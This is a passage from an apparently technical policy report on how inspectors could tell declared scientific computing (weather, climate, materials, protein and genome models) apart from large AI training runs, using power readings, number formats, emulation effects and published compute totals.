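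An operator could also contaminate the recordings by training while the inspector makes them. In the threshold set, 18 windows of training (90 seconds) among 340 windows of legitimate work were enough to make the monitor miss one of the hidden training runs. When training made up 7% of the recordings the model learned from, the monitor no longer flagged a separate run of full training at all.

An inspector can test the monitor by running known training and checking that it raises an alarm. This test exposed the monitor that lacked idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of such training. It would not have exposed the contaminated threshold, because that monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training while missing the hidden run. The inspector therefore has to make sure nobody trains while the reference recordings are being made. The recordings should also cover several days,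 because a monitor with references from a single session flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

This approach would suit a weather service that runs the same forecasting program every day, because the inspector could witness a few ordinary runs and then leave the monitor in place. It suits a university cluster less well, because new programs arrive constantly and each may need its own recording. Kimpson did not test how the effort required or the accuracy changes as the list of declared work grows.

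When operators disguised training in ways the detectors had not learned from, detection mostly stayed above 90%. In the hardest cases, Kimpson still flagged at least 99.9%, but detection fell to 43% for Rahman and Tajdari and to 48–88% for Gargiulo and Kulp. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their rate to at least 98% with an extra test.

### The missing test of scientific models

If an operator admits to training but says the model is for science, these detectors are much less useful. All 17 models in Gargiulo and Kulp are language or code models. Kimpson used one small transformer throughout. The training tasks Rahman and Tajdari name involve image and language models, including BERT and GPT-2. None of the three papers lists a weather, protein or materials model in training. They give evidence that an inspector can separate training from simulation, but they do not test whether an inspector can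 tell a protein model from a language model.

Training a protein model is likely to be hard to distinguish from training a language model, because both involve the backward pass and parameter update that make training recognisable. If the protein model is a transformer, most of the other arithmetic is the same too. Vocabulary size might still separate them. Proteins use an alphabet of about 20 amino acids, while large language models often have vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more, so a language model's last layer does far more computation. But vocabulary size is a design choice, and a language model that reads single letters would also have a small vocabulary.

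The older MIT collection comes closest to a test. It includes SchNet and DimeNet, networks that chemists use to predict the properties of molecules, alongside language models such as BERT. Tang and colleagues' 93% accuracy suggests that a chip's readings carry information about a network's design. But only 72 of the 3,430 jobs (about 2%) used SchNet or DimeNet, so the classifier could have got all of them wrong and still scored about 93%. These networks also have a very different design from BERT, so a classifier that separated them might have learned to recognise the design, and would then fail on a transformer trained on proteins.

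A more useful experiment would train the same transformer once on protein sequences and once on text, on the same chips with the same settings, and test whether a classifier could distinguish the two runs by their power readings better than chance. If it could not, power readings would not help check this kind of claim, and the inspector would need access to the data or training records.

Comparing a chip with its declared work has the same problem. If an operator declares that it trains protein models, the reference recordings have to include that training, and the monitor might then miss other training. This happened with Kimpson's contaminated recordings, where a monitor that had learned from some training runs of a small transformer stopped flagging other training runs of the same transformer. A monitor that had learned from a protein model might still flag a language model, particularly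 a much larger one, but Kimpson's results don't show this.

### Number format as a second sign

Scientific simulations traditionally store numbers in a 64-bit format, which keeps about 16 significant digits. The 16-bit formats common in AI keep about three at most, and AI chips increasingly calculate in 8 or even 4 bits.

Simulations need the extra digits because they add many small changes to large values. Suppose the air pressure in one cell of a weather simulation is 1,013 hectopascals and rises by 0.01 in each time step. With three significant digits, the computer stores 1,010 and rounds each sum back to 1,010, so the pressure never rises. Training can use less precise arithmetic because each batch of data gives only an approximate direction for changing the parameters. Even so, developers often keep a 32-bit copy of the parameters so that small updates are not lost to rounding.

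Heim and colleagues therefore listed the number formats in use as a way to tell AI from most scientific computing. Performance counters on the chips can record how many operations they do in each format. These counters would also let the inspector measure the amount of computation directly, without guessing the utilisation. But cloud companies don't usually collect this much detail about one customer, and collecting it is difficult when the customer rents the bare machine and controls all its software. Number formats would add to the evidence from the nine readings in Rahman and Tajdari, which do not include them.

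Nothing prevents an operator from training a model in 64-bit arithmetic, but it would be extremely slow. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, give the peak speeds of three current chips, in trillions of operations per second:

| Chip | 64-bit matrix arithmetic | 8-bit matrix arithmetic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 5,000 | 64 |
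| Nvidia B200 | 40 | 4,500 | 112 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.3 | 10,000 | 7,692 |

If the inspector's 1,000 chips were B200s, they could do at most about 7 × 10²² 64-bit operations in three weeks, compared with about 8 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations. The 64-bit total is only around 1% of the computation used to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. So if reliable counters covered the whole period and showed only 64-bit work, the inspector could rule out frontier training without examining the programs.

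Low-precision arithmetic does not prove that a chip is training AI, because inference uses it too. It is also becoming weaker evidence that the workload is AI at all.

### How low-precision chips produce 64-bit results

The Ozaki scheme multiplies matrices accurately on hardware that handles only small numbers. In its original form it works like long multiplication. To multiply 4,327 by 5,618 using only two-digit numbers, one can split the first into 43 and 27 and the second into 56 and 18. The four products are 43 × 56, 43 × 18, 27 × 56 and 27 × 18. Shifting each by the right number of places and adding them up gives the exact product, 24,309,086.

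The Ozaki scheme does this with whole matrices. It splits every 64-bit number into slices that fit an 8-bit format, multiplies the matrices of slices on the chip's fast AI units, and adds the results with the right scaling. According to Świrydowicz and colleagues, preserving 64-bit accuracy takes seven or eight slices when the numbers vary widely in size. Eight slices for each matrix could require up to 64 multiplications, though the program can skip those too small to affect the result.

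A newer version, Ozaki II, needs fewer low-precision matrix multiplications. It relies on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders from several suitable divisors uniquely identify a whole number below a certain size. For example, to multiply 23 by 31, one can divide both by 9, 10 and 11 and keep only the remainders. Dividing by 9 leaves 5 and 4. Their product is 20, which leaves 2 when divided by 9. The same steps with 10 and 11 leave 3 and 9. The only whole number below 990 (9 × 10 × 11) that leaves 2, 3 and 9 is 713, which is the product of 23 and 31. For 64-bit accuracy, Ozaki II uses 15 or 16 divisors, with one low-precision matrix multiplication for each.

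The method has moved quickly onto AI hardware. *Improved Scaling for Fast Mode of Ozaki Scheme II* (2026) traces it from a 2012 proposal to versions for 16-bit units in 2020, 8-bit integer units in 2024 and 8-bit floating-point units in 2026. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends it to 4-bit units. Users no longer have to write the code themselves, because Nvidia has built 64-bit emulation into cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix arithmetic. The library can fall back to ordinary 64-bit arithmetic when necessary. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that including the method in cuBLAS makes it available to anyone with Nvidia's chips.

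Scientists have good reasons to use emulation. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation*, a project description, mentions speedups of up to 13.2 times for 64-bit matrix multiplication on recent hardware. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) notes that emulation can also use less energy for the same work. The same paper describes another technique, iterative refinement, in which a program finds a rough solution in low precision and then corrects the remaining error in 64-bit arithmetic. A genuine simulation that uses either technique can therefore make the counters record many of the low-precision operations that once suggested AI.

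Emulation also inflates the operation count. If one 64-bit matrix multiplication becomes 16 multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, an inspector who counts every operation equally will overstate the useful computation about sixteenfold, and a modest physics project could appear to have done enough arithmetic for a large training run. Restricting low-precision formats, as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow, could also slow down simulations that depend on emulation.

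Researchers disagree about how many simulations this affects. Świrydowicz and colleagues argue that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific supercomputing. They all work for AMD, which competes with Nvidia, and they dispute that emulation can replace native 64-bit hardware. But their technical argument is sound within its scope. The Ozaki scheme speeds up multiplication of large matrices with few zeros. On two of the three chips they tested, the 8-bit integer version beat ordinary 64-bit arithmetic only when the matrices had at least about 4,000 rows and columns. They also measured 47 configurations of 11 applications and benchmarks, including programs for molecular motion, heat conduction and neutron transport. Most of the 64-bit work in such programs consists of operations other than this kind of multiplication, and the scheme cannot handle them.

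Emulation also took about three times as much memory for the largest matrices tested, and it lost accuracy when the numbers within a matrix differed enormously in size, while native 64-bit arithmetic did not. Argonne wants to establish when emulation is safe and when the overhead cancels the benefit. For now, an inspector could expect many simulations to do a good deal of native 64-bit work, and could ask for an explanation if there was none.

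The choice of chip may also be a clue. A B300 does native 64-bit matrix arithmetic at about one-thirtieth of the speed of a B200, so an operator would have little reason to buy thousands of B300s for simulations that need it. But this clue will become less useful if chips with fast 64-bit units become scarce. Świrydowicz and colleagues list AMD's MI455X at 5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, far below the MI355X. Nvidia's Rubin has a native speed of 33 trillion, but the company advertises 200 trillion for emulated matrix multiplication. On its website, Nvidia presents emulation as an efficient alternative to higher-precision hardware. Laboratories may soon have to run simulations on AI-oriented chips because little else is on sale.

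Power readings may distinguish emulated simulations from AI training more reliably than number formats do. An emulated simulation uses the same arithmetic units as AI, but it has no backward pass or parameter update. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier reached 97% accuracy overall, even though the non-AI workloads included plain matrix multiplication in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. Emulation could mislead Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, whose first stage relies on memory use and power draw to decide whether work is AI. A simulation that fills the memory and runs the matrix units at full speed might be classed as AI at that stage, and the classifier would then have to rule out training from the rhythm alone.

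## Weather, materials and physics models and how much computation they need

The amount of computation might distinguish a scientific model from a language model, even if power readings cannot. An operator who says that a cluster spent three weeks training a weather model implies that the model needed that much computation, and an inspector can compare this with published models.

The comparison helps only if scientific models need much less computation than frontier training and will continue to need less. The main reason to expect this is that scientific data is more limited. Language models learn from trillions of words, but weather models have only one atmosphere to learn from, and detailed records of it cover only some decades.

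### How an AI weather model learns

Most AI weather models are trained on a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes a widely used one called ERA5 by combining old observations with a physics-based weather model. ERA5 contains hourly estimates of the whole atmosphere over several decades, at grid points a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km at the equator.

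Google DeepMind's GraphCast was an early success with this method. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. Each state of the atmosphere has about a million grid points with 227 numbers at each, such as the temperature, wind and humidity at different heights. One training step works like this:

1. The computer picks a moment from the archive and gives the network the state at that moment and the state six hours earlier.
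2. The network predicts the state six hours later.
3. The computer compares the prediction with what ERA5 has for that time. The error score is the average of the squared differences, with more weight on some heights than others.
4. The computer adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

To forecast ten days ahead, the trained network takes 40 of these six-hour steps, using its own predictions as input for the next step. Small errors build up along the way, so later in training GraphCast had to predict up to 12 steps in a row before being scored.

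GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, about 1/1,900 as many as the Llama 3 model in the earlier examples. It beat ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, and it produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip.

### Two estimates of GraphCast's computation

Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Each has a peak speed of 275 trillion operations per second, and four weeks is about 2.42 million seconds:

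32 × 275 × 10¹² × 2.42 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.1 × 10²² FLOP

This is a ceiling, and the 40% utilisation assumed earlier for language models would reduce it to 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The other estimate counts the model's operations. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues ran GraphCast's public code through a tool that counts operations and got 2.97 × 10¹³ FLOP for one forward pass (*On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, 2026). Tripling that to include the backward pass, then multiplying by 300,000 steps of 32 examples each, gives 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the main training phase. The later phase, with several predictions in a row, adds about 2.2 × 10²⁰, for a total of around 10²¹ FLOP.

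If both figures are about right, GraphCast ran at only about 5% of its chips' peak speed. Subramanian and colleagues explain that memory limits the speed of the model's operations on a graph. An inspector who assumed 40% would have overestimated the computation eightfold.

A dishonest operator could exploit this by declaring an inefficient weather model, then training a language model efficiently on the same chips and getting eight times as much useful arithmetic as the declaration implied. An inspector would find it hard to reject the excuse that the code is slow, because that was true of GraphCast. The inspector would have to time the declared program on a few chips to see how slow it is.

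The formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token doesn't give a definite operation count for GraphCast either, because it is unclear what a token is in that model. The network does most of its computation on a mesh of 40,962 nodes. Counting each node as a token gives about a tenth of the operations that Subramanian and colleagues counted, while counting each of the million grid points gives 2.6 times as many as they did.

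The formula works very well for a plain transformer. Subramanian and colleagues trained one with 1.24 billion parameters on 4.6 million examples, counting repeats. The model divides each state of the atmosphere into 64,800 patches. The formula gives 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and their detailed count is 2.25 × 10²¹. An estimate based on the hardware, 64 A100s running for 3.3 days at about 40% utilisation, agrees with both. An inspector could check a declaration of these figures with simple arithmetic.

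The same researchers matched GraphCast's accuracy with a 204-million-parameter transformer that used less than a tenth of GraphCast's computation. An old model's total computation is therefore a poor guide to how much its field needs now. If an operator declares a GraphCast-sized run today, the inspector could reasonably ask why it needs that much computation.

### The weather models now in operation

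ECMWF put its own AI model, AIFS Single, into regular operation on 25 February 2025. The model uses a transformer for most of its processing. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.1, which followed in August. ECMWF trained this version for 260,000 steps on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022, then for about 7,900 steps on its more recent operational data.

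Training version 1.1 of AIFS took about three days in total on A100s in Italy's Leonardo supercomputer. Each copy of the model occupies four chips, so processing a batch of 16 examples at once takes 64 chips. The first version, which *AIFS* (2024) describes, took about a week on 64 A100s. The example cluster of 1,000 A100s could train version 1.1 about a hundred times in three weeks.

ECMWF added an ensemble version of AIFS on 1 July 2025. It makes 51 slightly different forecasts at a time to show the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF launched AIFS v2 on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026), but the core architecture of AIFS Single did not change, according to the ECMWF newsletter.

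*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest model, a much larger operational system that issues a new global forecast every hour. For temperature near the ground, cloud cover and similar variables, it has a grid point every tenth of a degree, about six times as many points as GraphCast. It also learns from satellite images, rainfall estimates and weather station data, and can use the latest satellite images directly as input. Its error score is calculated from a range of forecasts instead of one, and is worse when that range is too narrow or too wide.

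Google trained two copies of WeatherNext 3, each for about 6.7 days. Training both took 4.8 chip-years on TPU v4 chips and 8.9 on the newer TPU7x, an average of about 370 chips per copy. The TPU7x has a peak speed of about 2,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so most of the computation probably ran on the TPU7x.

| Model | Chips and time | FLOP at peak speed | Likely FLOP used |
|---|---|---|---|
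| GraphCast | 32 TPU v4, 4 weeks | 2.1 × 10²² | about 10²¹ |
| First AIFS | 64 A100, 1 week | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.6–5 × 10²¹ |
| 1.24-billion-parameter transformer (Subramanian and colleagues) | 64 A100, 3.3 days | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 2.25 × 10²¹ |
| WeatherNext 3, both copies | 4.8 chip-years TPU v4, 8.9 chip-years TPU7x | 6.9 × 10²³ | 0.3–3 × 10²³ |

The ranges for AIFS and WeatherNext 3 assume a utilisation between GraphCast's 5% and the 40% of an efficient transformer.

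Even if its chips had run at peak speed, WeatherNext 3 would have used a ninth of the computation of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and about a fourteenth of the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. But that peak figure is 32 times the one for GraphCast, which came less than four years earlier. If computation kept growing at that rate, it would pass 10²⁵ operations around 2029. Two models are a poor basis for a trend, but an inspector shouldn't assume that the totals will stay this low.

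Running a weather model also takes a lot of chip time. One WeatherNext 3 forecast takes 6.3 minutes on four TPU v5p chips, and a full ensemble has 64 forecasts. Producing an ensemble every hour would keep about 27 chips busy all year, which is twice as many chip-years as training took. A weather service could therefore truthfully declare more inference than training.

### ORBIT's large clusters and small totals

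Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has trained climate models in a way that looks much more like frontier AI training. *ORBIT* (2024) describes transformers with up to 113 billion parameters that ran on 49,152 GPUs of the laboratory's Frontier supercomputer. An inspector who looked only at parameter and chip counts would see a model larger than the Llama 3 example on more than five times as many processors.

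The total computation was small. On all 49,152 GPUs, training the largest model ran at 684 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and took 0.8 hours for one pass through its 1.2 million training examples, or about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The full 2.5 passes took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or two hours on the whole machine. Training Llama 3 took about 1,300 times as much computation. The laboratory also trained a version of each model on more weather variables, so the whole project used more, but probably only a few times more.

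The chips ran at only about 7% of their peak speed, so assuming 40% would again have led to a large overestimate.

Many runs of this kind are scaling tests, which measure how much faster a program runs on more chips. A test needs only enough steps to time the program reliably, so it can occupy a whole supercomputer for a short time without producing a useful model. The forecasts in *ORBIT* came from a version with 115 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the largest.

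In *ORBIT-2*, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe a successor that turns coarse climate maps into detailed ones. They ran models with up to 10 billion parameters on 32,768 GPUs, and later tests used 65,536. The largest model reached 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, a speed the system would have to sustain for 64 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The smallest model, with 9.5 million parameters, could go through all 367,920 of its global training examples in about one second on that many GPUs. The accuracy results in the paper's first version come from the two smallest models, the larger of which has 126 million parameters.

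Reported token counts can also overstate the computation. Wang and colleagues report sequences of up to 4.2 billion tokens, far longer than a language model's, but this number describes the detailed output map. The transformer works on the coarse input map, merges the weather variables and compresses areas where little is happening. In an example with about 1.2 billion tokens, these steps reduce the number it processes to around 280,000. An inspector who put the larger number into the formula would overestimate the computation more than four thousandfold.

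For this kind of project, the declaration should therefore give the size of the cluster, the length of every run and the number of examples each run processed. A claim that a climate model occupied all of Frontier for two hours would be easy to believe, but a claim of two months would need a good explanation.

### Materials and physics models

UMA, a family of models from Meta, predicts how atoms interact, which lets chemists simulate molecules and materials without a slow quantum-mechanical calculation at every step. *UMA* (2025) describes training the models in two stages on materials, molecules, catalysts, molecular crystals and porous solids called metal-organic frameworks. According to *UniFFBench* (2025), a comparison of such models with laboratory measurements, the training data contain half a billion atomic structures. The largest UMA model has up to 1.4 billion parameters, but only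 about 50 million are active, so using the full number in the formula would overstate the computation by a factor of 28.

If a structure has 50 atoms on average and each atom counts as a token, one pass through the data takes roughly 6 × 50 million × 25 billion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. This is probably much too low, because such networks also do calculations for each pair of neighbouring atoms. But even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, ten passes would take less than 10²² FLOP.

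Microsoft's MatterGen generates new crystal structures instead of analysing existing ones. It has under 50 million parameters and was trained on about 600,000 structures with at most 20 atoms in each repeating unit. Under the same generous assumption, a thousand training passes over this data would take less than 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

In physics, the research collaboration Polymathic AI has built Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters that predicts how fluids, plasmas and similar systems change over time. Most of its training data come from the Well, a 15-terabyte collection of simulations that the collaboration also published. At four bytes per number, the Well holds nearly 4 trillion numbers. If each token represents about a thousand numbers, such as a patch of 16 by 16 points with four variables each, the Well contains about 4 billion tokens. Training on all of them once would take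 roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a hundred passes would take roughly 3 × 10²¹.

The assumptions behind these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more for any of the three models to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Does finite data limit plausible computation?

The argument for a ceiling on training computation is that extra computation improves a model only while the model can still learn from the data. Past that point, an operator has no scientific reason to continue training. An inspector who knew the size of a field's data could then estimate the largest plausible training run.

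Subramanian and colleagues trained weather models of many sizes on ERA5 with up to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and found a regular relationship between computation and error. They used it to predict the results of two larger runs, but both did worse than predicted. The first used 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and went through the data about 6 times, and the second used 2.25 × 10²¹ FLOP and went through it about 14 times. The larger model's error was lower on the years it had trained on than on new ones, which suggests that it had begun to memorise the data. A standard remedy for memorising narrowed this gap but did not bring the error down to the predicted level.

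Their results also suggest that a frontier-sized run on ERA5 would be strange, and an operator who declared one would have a lot to explain. In their experiments, the best number of training examples grew with computation to the power of 0.431. At that rate, going from 2.25 × 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP would take 37 times as many examples, or about 500 passes through the same archive. The 14 passes in the smaller run were already too many. The exact number is unreliable because it extrapolates far beyond the range where the relationship held.

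WeatherNext 3 very likely used more than ten times the computation at which Subramanian and colleagues saw diminishing returns, yet it outperformed its predecessor. Google extended the reanalysis data back to 1959, added observations and finer maps, and trained the model to predict a range of outcomes. Subramanian and colleagues tested models that make a single prediction, and they note that other training goals may scale differently. The diminishing returns they saw therefore apply to one dataset and one way of training on it.

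Simulation can also produce new data. ORBIT learned from 1.2 million examples of weather simulated by ten climate models, while the ERA5 data that Subramanian and colleagues used has about 350,000 hourly states. Physicists can run more simulations whenever they have the computing time, and chemists can calculate the energies of more atomic structures, so this data has no fixed limit. However, a model that learns from a simulation also learns the simulation's errors, which is one reason to tune it on ERA5 afterwards, as Oak Ridge did.

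An operator that claims to have produced a hundred times more simulated data than anyone else should be able to show the simulation runs, which would have taken chip time of their own. This check helps less when the operator downloaded the data from a public archive, but then the inspector can look up how large the archive is.

Rising resolution may be the best reason to doubt that the ceiling is permanent. The ERA5 data that Subramanian and colleagues trained on amount to about 22 billion tokens, counting each of the 64,800 patches per state as one token. That is roughly 1/700 of Llama 3's 15 trillion. An archive with a point every kilometre instead of every 28 km would have almost 800 times as many points. If each patch still held the same number of points, the archive would contain about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Llama 3's training data.

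Such an archive would have to come mostly from simulation, because no decades-long record of observations covers the whole atmosphere in that detail. Neighbouring points also have similar weather, so a model probably learns less from a trillion weather tokens than from a trillion words. Google also saved computation by running 500,000 of WeatherNext 3's roughly 590,000 training steps on coarse maps with one point per degree, and moving to the finest maps only near the end. Higher resolution could justify much larger runs in future, but it doesn't make weather modelling a plausible explanation for every large run now.

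An honest operator may need several times the chip time it takes to train the finished model once, because ensembles, trial runs and failed runs also use chips. Subramanian and colleagues spent about 5,000 GPU-hours on their largest model, and about 6,000 on their other scaling experiments and on finding good settings. WeatherNext 2 consisted of four separately trained copies. A compute threshold for single training runs would not add these runs together, but an inspector accounting for three weeks of chip time has to. The operator should be able to list the trials, and each should be small enough for the data it used.

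On current evidence, a single run of up to about 10²³ FLOP is believable for a weather model, while one of 10²⁵ FLOP in weather, materials or physics would be out of line with anything published. Between those figures, the inspector should ask what new data justified the extra computation. The operator could show a large archive of simulations, but that would not prove that the chips trained on it, because an operator could generate or download an archive as cover and train on text instead. Data size can therefore show that a claim is implausible but cannot confirm it, and it is a weaker test for protein and genome models, which have far more data to learn from.

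## Protein and genome models that reach the scale of language models

Biologists have already trained a genome model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an amount of compute that would be hard to believe for a weather model. They have trillions of letters of DNA to learn from and can use almost the same training method as chatbot developers.

### Learning from amino acids and DNA letters

A protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence. At each hidden position, it gives a probability to each of the 20 amino acids. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct one. In base 2, the error is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, if the model gives all 20 the same probability, and 1 bit if it gives the correct one a probability of one half.

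This can teach a model some biology because evolution tends to preserve proteins that work. Two amino acids that are far apart in the chain may touch when the protein folds. If a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may keep its shape only if the other becomes smaller, so the two tend to change together across species. A model that predicts one from the other has learned something about the protein's shape without being given that shape. *ESM*, Latent Space's interview with Alex Rives, who led work on the family of such models with that name, recounts that this ability improved predictably with more computation. Biologists therefore have a scientific reason to train large models.

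Genome models often predict the next letter instead, as chatbots predict the next token. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes the best-documented large example, Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute developed with Nvidia and several universities. To judge a mutation, a user compares the probabilities that Evo 2 gives to the DNA sequence with and without it. A much lower probability with the mutation suggests that it is harmful. In tests on BRCA1, a gene associated with breast cancer, Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at separating benign mutations from potentially harmful ones, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). The model can also write new DNA one letter at a time, and Brixi and colleagues used it to generate sequences as long as a small bacterial genome.

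DNA has four letters, so each carries at most 2 bits, while a text token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 16.6. Much of the DNA in complex organisms is repetitive or does not code for proteins. Brixi and colleagues gave repetitive stretches a tenth of the normal weight in the error score, and found that training on raw genomes of complex organisms gave poor results. A model therefore probably learns much less from a trillion DNA letters than from a trillion text tokens, even though each letter takes as much arithmetic to process as a token.

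Structure predictors such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 calculate a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, usually aligned with related sequences from other species. They learn from known structures, which are much scarcer than sequences because researchers have to determine them in a laboratory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training computation as specialised models such as AlphaFold. A structure predictor would therefore be an odd explanation for a very large training run.

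The newer predictor ESMFold2 can use aligned sequences, as AlphaFold 3 does, but *Biological molecules as language* explains that it can also take its information from a separate protein language model. Its developers froze that language model's parameters while they trained the rest. The frozen part therefore needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. An inspector who applied the usual formula to all the parameters would overestimate the computation.

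### Checking the published totals

Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters, and Brixi and colleagues trained it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters:

6 × 40.3 × 10⁹ × 9.3 × 10¹² ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The Evo 2 paper also gives an estimate of 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but it evidently uses the same formula, so the match is not independent confirmation. The paper notes that this estimate ignores sequence length, which matters because the last stages of training used sequences of up to about a million letters. If every layer had used attention, the T/8D rule from earlier would add about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for those stages. But Evo 2 mixes attention with three kinds of convolution, an operation that combines each position with others through a learned filter. If attention made up a quarter of the layers, the omitted computation would be about 12% of the published total.

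The table compares Evo 2 with other biological models and with two general-purpose language models. Most of the figures come from Brixi and colleagues.

| Model | Trained on | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Published FLOP | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | DNA | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 2.25 × 10²⁴ |
| EDEN | DNA | 28 billion | 9.7 trillion | 1.95 × 10²⁴ | 1.63 × 10²⁴ |
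| ESM3 | proteins | 98 billion | 771 billion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 × 10²³ |
| xTrimo | proteins | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²³ | 6.0 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek V3 | text | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.28 × 10²⁴ | 3.29 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1, largest | text | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.64 × 10²⁵ | 3.65 × 10²⁵ |

The published training compute for ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, is 2.4 times what the formula gives. This is probably because the 771 billion tokens used in the formula are the size of the dataset, which the model went through about 2.4 times. An inspector should therefore ask whether a declared token count includes repeats before treating such a gap as suspicious.

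EDEN is the largest biological model of 2026 with a published compute total. AAP's *Basecamp Research launches world-first AI models for programmable gene insertion*, a company press release, reports that EDEN used 1.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,008 Nvidia Hopper chips. The inspector's example cluster has almost the same number of chips. If EDEN's chips were H100s, with a peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, training would have taken about eight weeks at 40% utilisation. The press release calls this amount of compute comparable to that of GPT-4-class models, though the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about three times as much.

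The year's other major release was much smaller. Biohub, a nonprofit founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, recruited the team behind ESM3, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026). In May, Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2 and the language model it builds on, ESMC. Biohub's researchers used ESMFold2 to design small proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology, and 36–88% of the designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B* lists 6 billion parameters and 2.37 × 10²³ training FLOP, less than a quarter of ESM3's total.

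The formula can also estimate the number of training tokens from the total compute. ESMC's total implies about 6.6 trillion tokens, and Biohub says the dataset contains 2.8 billion protein sequences. If the sequences average 300 amino acids, the model went through them about eight times. Eight passes in a declaration would be worth asking about, and a hundred would need a very good explanation.

### Growth since 2021

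Epoch AI found that the computation used for leading protein and genome language models had grown about 3.7-fold a year since May 2021, with a plausible range of 2 to 6. For specialised models, it had grown 2.2-fold a year. Growth seems to have paused since Evo 2's release in February 2025, at least among models with published totals. EDEN used slightly less computation than Evo 2. If 3.7-fold growth had continued from Evo 2's release, the largest model would by now have used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the European threshold.

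Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. The available training compute totals ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest were about a hundredth of the compute used to train frontier models. That ratio is uncertain because frontier developers often keep their totals secret. Epoch AI also knows little about the models that drug companies build for themselves.

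About one in five models in the database is a fine-tuned version of an existing model, most often ESM-2, an older protein model. Most laboratories that claim to train biological models should therefore need few chips, and only a handful of projects could be the real reason for a large cluster.

Epoch AI thinks the field lacks good data more than it lacks computation. Smaller models may also be able to do the same work as larger ones. According to the public code page for *Evo 2*, its 20-billion-parameter version matches the 40-billion-parameter one at twice the speed.

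However, the supply of DNA data can grow. Basecamp Research plans a collection that would expand the known genetic universe "by orders of magnitude", according to R&D World's *Basecamp Research partners with Anthropic, NVIDIA*. Evo 2 also went through its data only about once. Training a model of its size on ten times as many letters would take 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a compute cap based on today's data could soon keep honest biologists from training their models.

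### The hardest honest case

The size of a training run alone is no reason to doubt a claim that it was for a genome model. Evo 2 took about two-thirds as much computation to train as DeepSeek V3, a general-purpose language model, and uses about the same number of parameters per token. A cluster that could train Evo 2 could train DeepSeek V3 in about one and a half times as long. Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2 on short sequences first and long ones at the end, as is done for many language models. They chose this order because it works for text.

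The model's design might still differ from a language model's. When the Arc Institute developed the first Evo, it trained more than 300 small models and found that transformers improved less with scale than other designs when reading single DNA letters (Arc Institute's *Evo*). *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, the paper on EDEN, reports the opposite for microbial DNA, where the transformer design from Meta's Llama language models did best as the models grew. The earlier comparison stopped at 1 billion parameters and EDEN's went up to 28 billion, which may explain some of the disagreement. Either way, finding an ordinary chatbot design in a genome laboratory would give an inspector no reason to doubt the laboratory's claim.

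The training code may also fail to distinguish a genome model from a language model. Evo 2 reads its data as bytes, the units in which computers store ordinary characters, and some of its training sequences include the names of biological groups in Latin letters. The same program could probably train on English with few changes, and its code would still look like that of a genome project. Training this way would be inefficient, because the program would process each character separately, while a typical text token covers about four characters.

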